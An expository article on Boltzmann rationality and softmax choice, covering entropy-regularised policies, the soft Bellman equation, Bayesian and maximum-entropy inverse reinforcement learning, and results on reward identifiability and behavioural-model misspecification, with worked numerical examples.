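# Boltzmann rationality and the axiomatic case for entropy-regularised policies

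## What it means for an agent to be Boltzmann-rational

Boltzmann rationality is a mathematical model of imperfect choice. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. It therefore picks the best option most often, a slightly worse one fairly often, and a far worse one hardly ever. Economists use the model to predict which occupation or means of transport people will choose. Cognitive scientists use it to explain how people infer one another's goals, and roboticists use it to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The name comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical physics, in which the probability of a physical state falls exponentially with its energy.

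The simplest agent in decision theory always takes the option with the highest value, but people are less consistent. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) describes as robust the finding that experimental subjects who face the same options several times often choose differently, even when they get no feedback and so have nothing to learn by experimenting. A model of perfect maximisation gives any lower-valued choice a probability of zero, so a single such choice refutes it. A usable model must give every option some probability and specify how much.

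### The softmax rule

Call the set of options available in one decision a menu, and let each option a on it have a value Q(a), a number that measures how good the option is for the agent. A policy is a rule that gives each option a probability. The Boltzmann-rational policy, which machine-learning researchers call softmax and economists call multinomial logit, is

π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(b)).

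The sum runs over the whole menu and makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the agent favours better options.

If three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at β = 1 are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The agent therefore chooses the options with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At β = 3 the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. The ratio of any two probabilities is exp(β × the difference in value), so one extra unit of value multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3.

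The policy depends only on the differences between values, so adding 100 to every value leaves it unchanged. Multiplying every value by 3 does change it, in the same way as tripling β. Options worth 6, 3 and 0 at β = 1 get the same probabilities as options worth 2, 1 and 0 at β = 3. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that choice data can identify only the product of β and the scale of the values. A claim about the "right" β is therefore meaningless until that scale is fixed.

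At β = 0, the agent chooses uniformly at random, whatever the options' values. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the best option, or is split evenly among the best options if several tie. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues call β a "rationality coefficient" in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Many other authors use its reciprocal, the temperature, written α, τ or η, so choices become more random as the temperature rises. According to the review *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, the term "temperature" entered neural-network research through Hinton and Sejnowski's analogy with physics, where temperature governs how randomly the parts of a system behave.

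Of the alternatives to softmax, the ε-greedy agent shows most clearly what softmax assumes. It picks uniformly at random with probability ε and takes the best option the rest of the time. With ε = 0.5 and option values of 2, 1 and 0, it chooses the best option 67% of the time, as does the Boltzmann-rational agent at β = 1, but it chooses each of the other two equally often, about 17% of the time. If the worst option's value drops from 0 to −10, the ε-greedy agent still takes it one time in six, while the Boltzmann-rational agent takes it about once in 220,000 choices. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* considers it a defect of ε-greedy that it treats all bad options alike, because an agent that is still learning then wastes trials on actions that already look hopeless.

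Neither rule is obviously the right model of error, though. Someone who hesitates between two similar flats probably does err more when less is at stake, but someone using a keypad may press the wrong key regardless of the cost. To assume that costly mistakes are rare is to make a substantive assumption about where mistakes come from, and softmax also assumes that they become rarer at a precise exponential rate as their cost rises.

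### The same policy as a maximum

The softmax policy also solves an optimisation problem, and much of the case for it rests on this fact. The problem involves entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a).

Entropy, measured with natural logarithms, is 0 when one option has all the probability and log n when all n options are equally likely. In the three-option example, it falls from about 0.83 at β = 1 to about 0.21 at β = 3, and the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10.

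Imagine an agent that chooses a whole policy p at once, and wants to make

Σ_a p(a)Q(a) + (1/β)H(p)

as large as possible. The sum on the left is expected value, and the term added to it is the entropy bonus. Theorists call the policy that maximises the total an entropy-regularised policy. For any finite menu and any positive β, that policy is softmax and no other.

The proof takes a few lines. Write π for the softmax policy and Z for the sum Σ exp(βQ(b)) in its denominator. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives Q(a) = (1/β)(log π(a) + log Z). Put this into the objective, and for any policy p it becomes

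(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/π(a)).

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from π, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Because log x never exceeds x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = π. So the objective reaches its maximum, (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), only at the softmax policy.

Consider two options worth 1 and 0, with β = 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The expected value is 0.731 and the entropy is 0.582, so the total is 1.313, matching the formula's value of log(e + 1). Always taking the better option scores 1, since its entropy is zero, and tossing a fair coin scores 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193.

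The maximum of 1.313 is higher than the value of the best option on the menu. Pitis gives the general bounds: (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ) lies between the highest value and the highest value plus (1/β) log n. The algebra does not settle whether an agent has any reason to count this surplus as a gain. It does show that choices from a single menu can never distinguish an agent that makes mistakes with exponentially falling probability from one that maximises perfectly and values entropy. It also implies that a sound argument for the entropy bonus is an argument for softmax.

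### Choices that lead to further choices

Most behaviour of interest unfolds over many steps, and the standard model for it is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates it with golf. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, the transition probabilities describe where the ball may land, and each stroke has a reward of −1.

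A policy in an MDP gives a probability to each action in each state. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It depends on what the later states are worth, and the soft Bellman equation settles that by valuing a state at the maximum from the previous proof:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)].

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the highest Q-value, max Q(s,a), in place of the logarithm. Pitis shows that the soft equation has exactly one solution for each β in a finite MDP with γ below 1.

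The objective behind the recursion is total expected reward plus the policy's expected entropy along the way. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes that setting the temperature to zero restores the ordinary objective. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) shows that the optimal policy maximises expected Q-value plus entropy separately at each state, and so follows a Boltzmann distribution at each. The policy is π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))), so an action's probability depends on how far its Q-value falls short of the state's soft value, V(s).

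The term "Boltzmann policy" does not always refer to this policy. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for a softmax over the ordinary optimal Q-values, which assume that the agent chooses perfectly from the next step on. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe value a state by the total cost the agent can expect while following its own noisy policy, and *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) likewise replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average.

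These conventions produce different behaviour. Suppose an agent with β = 1 and no discounting can either take a guaranteed payoff of 1 or enter a room where it will choose between payoffs of 1 and 0.

| How the agent values the room | Value of the room | Probability of entering |
|---|---|---|
| By the best option inside (ordinary Bellman equation) | 1 | 50% |
| By the average over its own noisy choices inside | 0.731 | 43% |
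| By the soft Bellman equation | 1.313 | 58% |

An agent that averages over its own future choices avoids the room because it may choose badly there. An agent that follows the soft Bellman equation prefers the room because the equation adds an entropy bonus for having a choice, which a certain payoff doesn't receive. Only the soft Bellman agent maximises expected value plus entropy over the whole sequence. An observer who assumes the wrong convention will misjudge what a person values when they see that person enter the room.

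### Where the randomness comes from

Suppose that over many trials an agent chooses options worth 2, 1 and 0 with frequencies of 67%, 24% and 9%. The softmax formula with β = 1 fits these frequencies, but it does not explain why the choices vary.

A Boltzmann-rational agent may be one that wants the best option but sometimes fails to find it or to carry out its choice. *Inverse Rational Control* treats softmax this way, as suboptimality added to an otherwise optimal plan. On this reading, a low β means that the agent is unreliable and would benefit from help.

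Or perhaps the agent always takes the option that is best for it, but its values shift with moods or circumstances that the observer can't see, and Q records only the part the observer knows about. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), a survey of economic models of choice among distinct alternatives, explains why this idea appeals to economists. A single person who draws a new utility function on each occasion and then maximises it is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes, from which the experimenter samples at random. Nobody makes a mistake in either case. When the agent takes the option "worth 0", that option is the best one for it at that moment, and correcting the choice would do harm. When data pool many people, differences between them can also make choice look random even if each person is perfectly consistent, as *Robust Testing Of the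 Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out.

The agent may also randomise on purpose. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) in which subjects answered the same question three times in a row, knew about the repetition, and still gave different answers. They also cite Dwenger and colleagues (2016), who studied a clearinghouse for German university admissions. Applicants submit several rankings of universities at once, and only one, picked at random, counts. A significant fraction submitted rankings that contradict each other, with no strategic reason.

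This evidence supports deliberate randomisation in general much better than it supports an entropy bonus. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, people mix options to hedge, not because they like randomness itself. Such people must sometimes become less likely to choose an option when another is removed from the menu, because the two were useful only as a pair. A softmax agent with fixed values cannot do this, because removing an option shrinks the sum in the denominator and raises every remaining probability.

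An estimate of β is ambiguous in the same way. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* fits softmax to young people's choices in a learning task and acknowledges that a β of zero may reflect random choice, exploration, or the model's inability to capture what the participants were doing.

### Describing choice and recommending it

Whether agents choose with softmax probabilities is a descriptive question that can be answered from records of their choices, but those records can't settle the normative question of whether an agent should choose that way. The same mathematics is used for both questions. Pitis remarks that the psychologist Duncan Luce wanted to model human choice, whereas his own paper uses similar conditions to prescribe what an artificial agent should do.

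The descriptive and normative claims need different support. Someone who infers a person's goals from noisy behaviour needs only the descriptive claim, and may be content if it is roughly true. Designing an agent to follow a softmax policy requires a reason for it to randomise, which is not obvious because a fully observed MDP always has an optimal policy without any randomness. Pitis also proves that, with discounting, the reward a softmax policy earns never falls as β rises, so no finite β beats an infinite one on reward alone. A normative case for softmax therefore has to include something else, such as the resources needed to decide precisely, uncertainty about the rewards, or a value in having options. If the randomness is simply error, it is hard to see how the normative question applies, since no agent ought to make mistakes at a particular exponential rate.

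### Origins

The formula began as a description of comparisons between two items. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare two stimuli by drawing a normally distributed value for each and picking the higher. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons instead has the exponential form, in which the probability that A beats B is exp(βQ(A)) divided by exp(βQ(A)) + exp(βQ(B)). In 1959 Luce covered menus of any size with an axiom about the ratio of two options' probabilities, which implies that each option has a positive weight and that its probability is its share of the total weight. This rule becomes softmax if the weight is also assumed to be an exponential function of the option's reward, an assumption that Bobu, Scobee and colleagues make explicit in *LESS is More* (2020). McFadden, who recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone,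 Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, made the multinomial logit a practical tool for economists and tied it to consumers who maximise a partly random utility.

Cognitive scientists adopted the rule as a "soft" principle of rationality, in Baker and colleagues' phrase, which lets an observer make sense of a person who strays a little from the direct path. In machine learning, the earliest methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assumed that the demonstrator acted optimally. According to Ghosal and colleagues, several groups with different motivations then converged on the Boltzmann form at about the same time, and later work extended it from demonstrations to comparisons, corrections and even when a person presses a robot's stop button. Pitis calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.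 The Boltzmann form also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models in which people compare pairs of responses and the Bradley–Terry formula converts their judgements into a reward.

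## Inferring a reward from noisy behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent act, usually in an MDP whose transition probabilities the observer knows, and looks for a reward function that explains the agent's actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem to machine learning. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes it recommends improved on the earlier ones by 16–24%.

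A reward function is more useful to an observer than a record of how often the agent takes each action in each state, because the reward function also predicts what the agent will do when its surroundings change. The record is enough if the observer only wants to copy the agent.

### Why the inference needs a model of behaviour

Someone who always drinks tea may be maximising a reward that favours tea or minimising a reward that favours coffee. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer has to assume some link between rewards and actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this link a behavioural model.

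The simplest behavioural model is perfect maximisation, which rules out any mistakes. Suppose a person drinks tea on eight mornings out of ten and coffee on two. An observer using this model must conclude that both drinks give the person equal reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Even the choices of an agent that never errs reveal little about its reward, because they show which action is best but not by how much. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this point to ε-greedy agents, whose mistakes are equally common however much reward they lose.

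The Boltzmann model deals with both problems. It makes the coffee mornings unlikely instead of impossible, and it predicts an even split under indifference, so the observed choices can count as evidence against indifference. At β = 1, a reward difference of 1.39 in favour of tea predicts tea 80% of the time. The ten observed choices are about seven times as probable under that reward as under indifference.

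### Bayesian IRL

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a general method on comparisons of this kind. The observer starts with a prior P(R), which spreads belief over the possible reward functions before any data arrive. The likelihood then states how probable an action would be if a given reward function R were the true one:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s,b)).

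Q\* is the ordinary optimal Q-value under R, which assumes that every later choice will be perfect. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is trying to earn reward, not exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. Given R, the observed choices are then independent and their probabilities multiply. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the observer's belief after seeing the data:

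P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R).

In the tea drinker example, an observer might consider only two candidate rewards, one in which tea is worth 1 more than coffee and one in which coffee is worth 1 more than tea. At β = 1, each tea morning multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by e, about 2.72, and each coffee morning divides them by e. Eight tea mornings and two coffee mornings therefore multiply the odds by e⁶, or about 403. An observer who started at even odds ends up 99.8% sure that the person prefers tea. One who started at nine to one for coffee ends up at about 45 to one for tea.

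Realistic problems have a separate reward for every state, so the prior matters more. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, and a prior concentrated near zero for tasks in which most states are neither good nor bad. They cannot list every reward function, so their algorithm takes a random walk among them. It accepts each step with a probability that depends on the ratio of the proposed reward function's posterior probability to the current one's. In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that an observer who must act while still uncertain should follow the optimal policy for the posterior average of the reward functions, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards.

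In their experiments, the demonstrators acted in random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of demonstrator was a learning algorithm stopped before it had found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Neither kind of demonstrator made softmax errors, so the result is mildly reassuring about using a softmax likelihood. But Ng and Russell's algorithm assumed optimal behaviour, so this was not a hard test.

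The method is computationally demanding because each new reward function requires new Q-values. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) reaches a Boltzmann model from a different starting point. It describes each trajectory, a whole sequence of states and actions, by a list of features f. For a drive across town, the features might be the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The reward of a trajectory is θ·f, a weighted sum of its features, and the task is to find the weights θ.

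Ziebart and colleagues build on an observation by Abbeel and Ng. If a policy produces the same average feature totals as the demonstrator, it also earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. An imitator can therefore match the demonstrator's performance without knowing what the demonstrator values. Because many mixtures of routes have the same averages, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, arguing that it adds no preference beyond what the features require.

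The result follows from the proof that softmax maximises expected value plus entropy. Write f̃ for the observed feature averages and attach a multiplier θ to the requirement that a distribution p over trajectories should match them. The problem is then to maximise

H(p) + θ·(E_p[f] − f̃).

Since θ·f̃ does not depend on p, what remains is entropy plus the expected value of θ·f. That is the entropy-bonus problem at β = 1, with whole trajectories as the options, so the solution is

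P(trajectory) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories. The multipliers have become the reward weights.

To fit the weights, an observer maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-probability of the data is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the feature average that the model expects. The gradient is therefore

f̃ − E_θ[f],

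the observed features minus the expected ones. If the demonstrator drives more motorway miles than the model expects, the weight on motorway miles goes up.

Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 8 trips out of 10 and a side road on the other 2, and let the only feature be 1 for the motorway and 0 for the side road. At θ = 0 the model's expected feature value is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and θ should rise. At θ = 1 the expected value is 0.731 and the gradient falls to 0.069. At θ = log 4, or about 1.39, the expected value is exactly 0.8, so the gradient is zero and the fitting stops.

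Ziebart and colleagues prefer to spread probability over whole routes, and explain why with a small road map. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. The first two share an opening stretch and then divide, while the third is separate from the start. Their model gives each route a third of the probability. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood compares only the two actions available at A, which are equally good, so the third route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. Under this likelihood, the probabilities would be different for drivers going from B to A, because they would face different junctions. The soft Bellman equation also gives each route a third. It adds log 2 to the value of the junction where the first two routes divide, so drivers are exp(log 2) = 2 times as likely to head there as to take the third route.

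The team tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the test set contained 7,403 trips.

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
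| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum-margin planning is designed to find a reward that makes the observed routes clearly better than the alternatives, which is hard when drivers are inconsistent. Both Boltzmann models outperform it. They differ by only 1.5 percentage points in the distance they share with the driver's route, so most of the improvement over the fastest route does not depend on which Boltzmann model is used. The gap in log-probability is larger. If the logarithms are natural, the route-based model assigned nearly three times as much probability to the drivers' actual routes as the other did, on a geometric average.

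### Entropy when outcomes are random

On a road map, each turn leads to one place. When chance also affects what happens, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method weights each trajectory by the probability of its random outcomes times exp(reward). They present this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. A simple bet shows how inaccurate it can be in other cases. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives +2 or −2 with equal probability.

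| Trajectory | Chance, given the action | Reward | Chance × exp(reward) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 21% |
| Gamble and win | 0.5 | +2 | 3.69 | 78% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.5 | −2 | 0.07 | 1% |

Both actions have an expected reward of zero, yet the agent in this model gambles 79% of the time and wins 98% of its gambles, as if it could control how the coin lands. Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the probability into the exponent, which gives exp(reward + log probability). A lucky trajectory's low probability therefore only subtracts a log term from its reward. For winning, that term is log 2, about 0.69, which is small compared with the gain of 2.

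Forcing the coin to be fair does not fully solve the problem. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the entropy of the agent's actions and the entropy of the environment's transitions. An agent that earns a bonus for the total gets an extra 0.69 for tossing a fair coin, so it gambles two-thirds of the time.

The remedy is to count only the first part, which has the name causal entropy:

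H = E[−Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)].

Ziebart (2010) developed the principle of maximum causal entropy in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. "Causal" means that each action depends only on past and present states (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, 2026). Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, prove that maximising causal entropy subject to feature matching yields the soft Bellman equation. Under this equation, the Q-value of a gamble that pays 2 or −2 with equal probability is its expected reward, 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so an agent whose only alternative is also worth 0 takes the gamble 50% of the time. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward weights is the observed minus the expected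 features. When transitions are deterministic, their entropy is zero, and maximising causal entropy is the same as maximising the entropy of whole trajectories.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter. They generated five flights of 100 time steps each by adding noise to a controller designed for hovering, then used two methods to recover the cost function. Maximum-margin planning did poorly because no cost function made such unsteady flights optimal. The causal method recovered a cost function whose optimal controller hovered at least as well as the demonstrator, and often better. An observer who treats a demonstrator's wobbles as noise can thus learn to outperform the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer add that the same gradient method can fit rewards that are not linear in the features, such as neural networks, and still works well in practice. The feature-matching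 argument does not apply to such rewards, so the method is then justified only as maximum likelihood estimation.

### What the data leave open

Now suppose that the Boltzmann model is exactly right and the observer has unlimited data. Some questions about the reward still have no answer.

One concerns its scale, which, as Pitis concluded, choices cannot separate from β. If a person chooses A over B in 8 trials out of 10, the best estimate of the odds is 4 to 1, so

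β × (R(A) − R(B)) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

A reward difference of 1.39 with β = 1 fits the choices perfectly, and so does a difference of 0.139 with β = 10. Under the second fit, the person cares less about which option they get but chooses more carefully. Suppose an assistant could secure A for the person through effort with a disutility of 0.5 on the same scale as R. The effort would be worthwhile under the first fit but wasteful under the second.

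The observer can learn the ratios between reward differences without knowing β. If a person chooses A over B in four trials out of five, and B over C in two out of three, then β times the reward difference is log 4 for the first pair and log 2 for the second. The first difference is therefore twice the second. Many researchers set β to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units, which is harmless unless they compare the rewards with something measured on another scale, such as money or another person's rewards.

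A second ambiguity arises when choices lead to further choices. Potential shaping assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a walker is three blocks from home. One possible reward function gives a reward only on arrival. Another also adds 1 for every block closer to home and subtracts 1 for every block further away. Without discounting, the total reward for every route home is exactly 3 higher under the second function, because any reward lost on a detour is regained on the way back. The difference is the same for every route, so an observer cannot tell from the walk whether the walker enjoys getting closer or only being home.

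In the soft Bellman equation, shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s). The policy depends on the difference between them and doesn't change.

Cao and colleagues describe the full extent of this freedom for a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β. Pick any function v that gives a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy π and has v as its soft value function:

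R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The data determine π but do not constrain v. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, there are 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 unknowns, one value of v for each state.

### Learning from more than one environment

The missing numbers matter when the observer wants to predict behaviour in a new setting. For example, suppose a hallway has a left door to a kitchen and a right door to a garage, and a woman with β = 1 goes left 80% of the time. She may like the left door itself, by an amount a, or prefer the kitchen to the garage, by an amount b. Ignoring discounting, the observer can infer only that a + b = 1.39.

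If the rooms are swapped, her preference for going left becomes a − b, and one more set of observations is enough to determine a and b. If she then goes left 20% of the time, a is 0 and only the kitchen matters to her. If she still goes left 80% of the time, b is 0 and only the door matters. If she goes left half the time, a and b are both 0.69.

Differences in patience can also separate a from b. If the room is one step further away than the door, its value is discounted to γb. Two people with the same tastes but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 would show preferences of a + 0.9b and a + 0.5b. The difference is 0.4b, which gives b.

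Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two agents that face different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the two environments differ enough, in a sense defined by a set of linear equations, then either the agents' policies determine a shared reward up to an added constant, or no single reward fits both policies. They assume β is known, so a second environment does not by itself remove the ambiguity of scale. They also warn that when the environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities cause large errors in the inferred reward.

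Demonstrations cost time and money, so it matters which environments they are collected in. In a robotics laboratory, for example, changing the friction or the mass of an object is easy, but every demonstration needs a skilled operator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that lets the observer choose the environment for each demonstration. The algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it requests the next demonstration in the environment where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain.

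They prove that the loss from using the learned reward in the worst available environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its rivals to learn an equally transferable reward. No choice of environments reveals rewards in states that the expert can never reach. The main guarantees also assume that the expert is exactly Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and any departure from this adds an error that grows with the size of the departure.

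### Reading other feedback as a choice

People also reveal what they want through comparisons, corrections and the off switch. Roboticists have brought these signals under one rule, reward-rational choice, which treats each as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options. Every option c stands for some behaviour ψ(c) by the robot, and the person picks c with probability

P(c | R) = exp(βR(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(βR(ψ(c′))).

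| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any trajectory | That trajectory |
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories | The one chosen |
| Correction | Any push on the robot's arm | The planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | The robot stops, or carries on |

With two options, the Boltzmann model is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives a likelihood for any kind of feedback, so an observer can update a single posterior on a demonstration, a correction and a comparison in turn. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, since the same person may compare two videos reliably but push a heavy robot arm clumsily.

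What a robot can learn from the feedback depends on the options the person had. Suppose a robot is carrying a tray to a guest and is about to cross a wet floor. Its owner values crossing it at −2 and stopping at 0. The robot doesn't know whether the owner wants the tray delivered by a dry route, worth +2, or doesn't want it delivered at all, which would make the dry route worth −2.

If the owner can only press the off button or leave the robot alone, then at β = 1 they press it 88% of the time whether or not they want the tray delivered, so the robot learns nothing about that preference from a press. If the owner could also have steered the robot onto the dry route, an owner who wants the delivery presses the button 12% of the time, and one who doesn't presses it 79% of the time. After a press, a robot that began with even odds should be 87% sure that the owner doesn't want the tray delivered.

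## What happens when the assumed noise model is wrong

The robot with the tray became 87% sure that its owner didn't want the delivery only because it assumed that the owner could have steered it and chose with softmax probabilities. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and how they choose, so an observer cannot avoid such assumptions by learning both from behaviour.

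### Separating what people want from how they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, a function p that turns any reward function R into a policy p(R). The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and error. A planner and a reward function together explain an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The proof assumes that the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

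Every reward function R fits the observed policy π perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. An assistant with no other information also has no safe policy to follow, because for any policy there is a reward function under which its regret (the value it loses compared with the best policy) is at least half of the largest regret possible.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the policy π are about as simple as any explanation of it can be.

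| Reward function | Planner | What this implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Always outputs π | They want nothing and act from fixed habit |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | They want to do exactly what they do, and never err |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | They hate everything they do, and always choose the worst |

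Running the planner on the reward function produces π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd explanation is that program plus a few fixed lines. A sensible explanation, such as that a person likes tea, neglects the future and overestimates their luck, would have to specify the strength of each bias. If that makes it 50 bits longer than an absurd explanation, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit favours the absurd one by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

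Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with examples. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would need a number for the size of the effect on each product. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds. An explanation that matches one person's judgement of what is irrational therefore contains information about that person, which the policy π does not supply.

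The argument about reversed preferences doesn't need the conjecture. If we negate the reward function in any sensible explanation and make the planner negate its reward before planning, the two negations cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite. One could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but the designer would already have to know which explanation is sensible.

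People infer one another's wishes and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Suppose Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want the money and believe she is ahead. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and believe from his confident play that he has the better cards. Evidence that she works out the odds from the cards and ignores Bob's manner would favour the first explanation, but only for an observer who already knows how to interpret her thoughts.

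The Boltzmann model is a strong normative assumption, since it specifies the whole planner except for β. It rules out pure habit, because an agent with zero reward for everything would choose uniformly. Only the requirement that β be positive rules out reversed preferences, since exp(βR) = exp((−β)(−R)). The model still allows a person who wants to do exactly what they do. Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy gives R = (1/β) log π, which rewards each action according to how often the person takes it.

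### How much error the standard models tolerate

The observer has to assume some planner, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an observer with unlimited data. Let f be the behavioural model the observer assumes and g the process that produces the behaviour. The observer finds a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R), where R is the true reward. The model f is robust to g if R′ is equivalent to R for every possible R. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that an observer who assumes f infers a reward equivalent to R when f is correct.

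Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The looser standard requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when the best policy cannot be achieved and one must choose among the others.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
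|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximisation | None | None |
| Softmax over ordinary optimal Q-values | Any process that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

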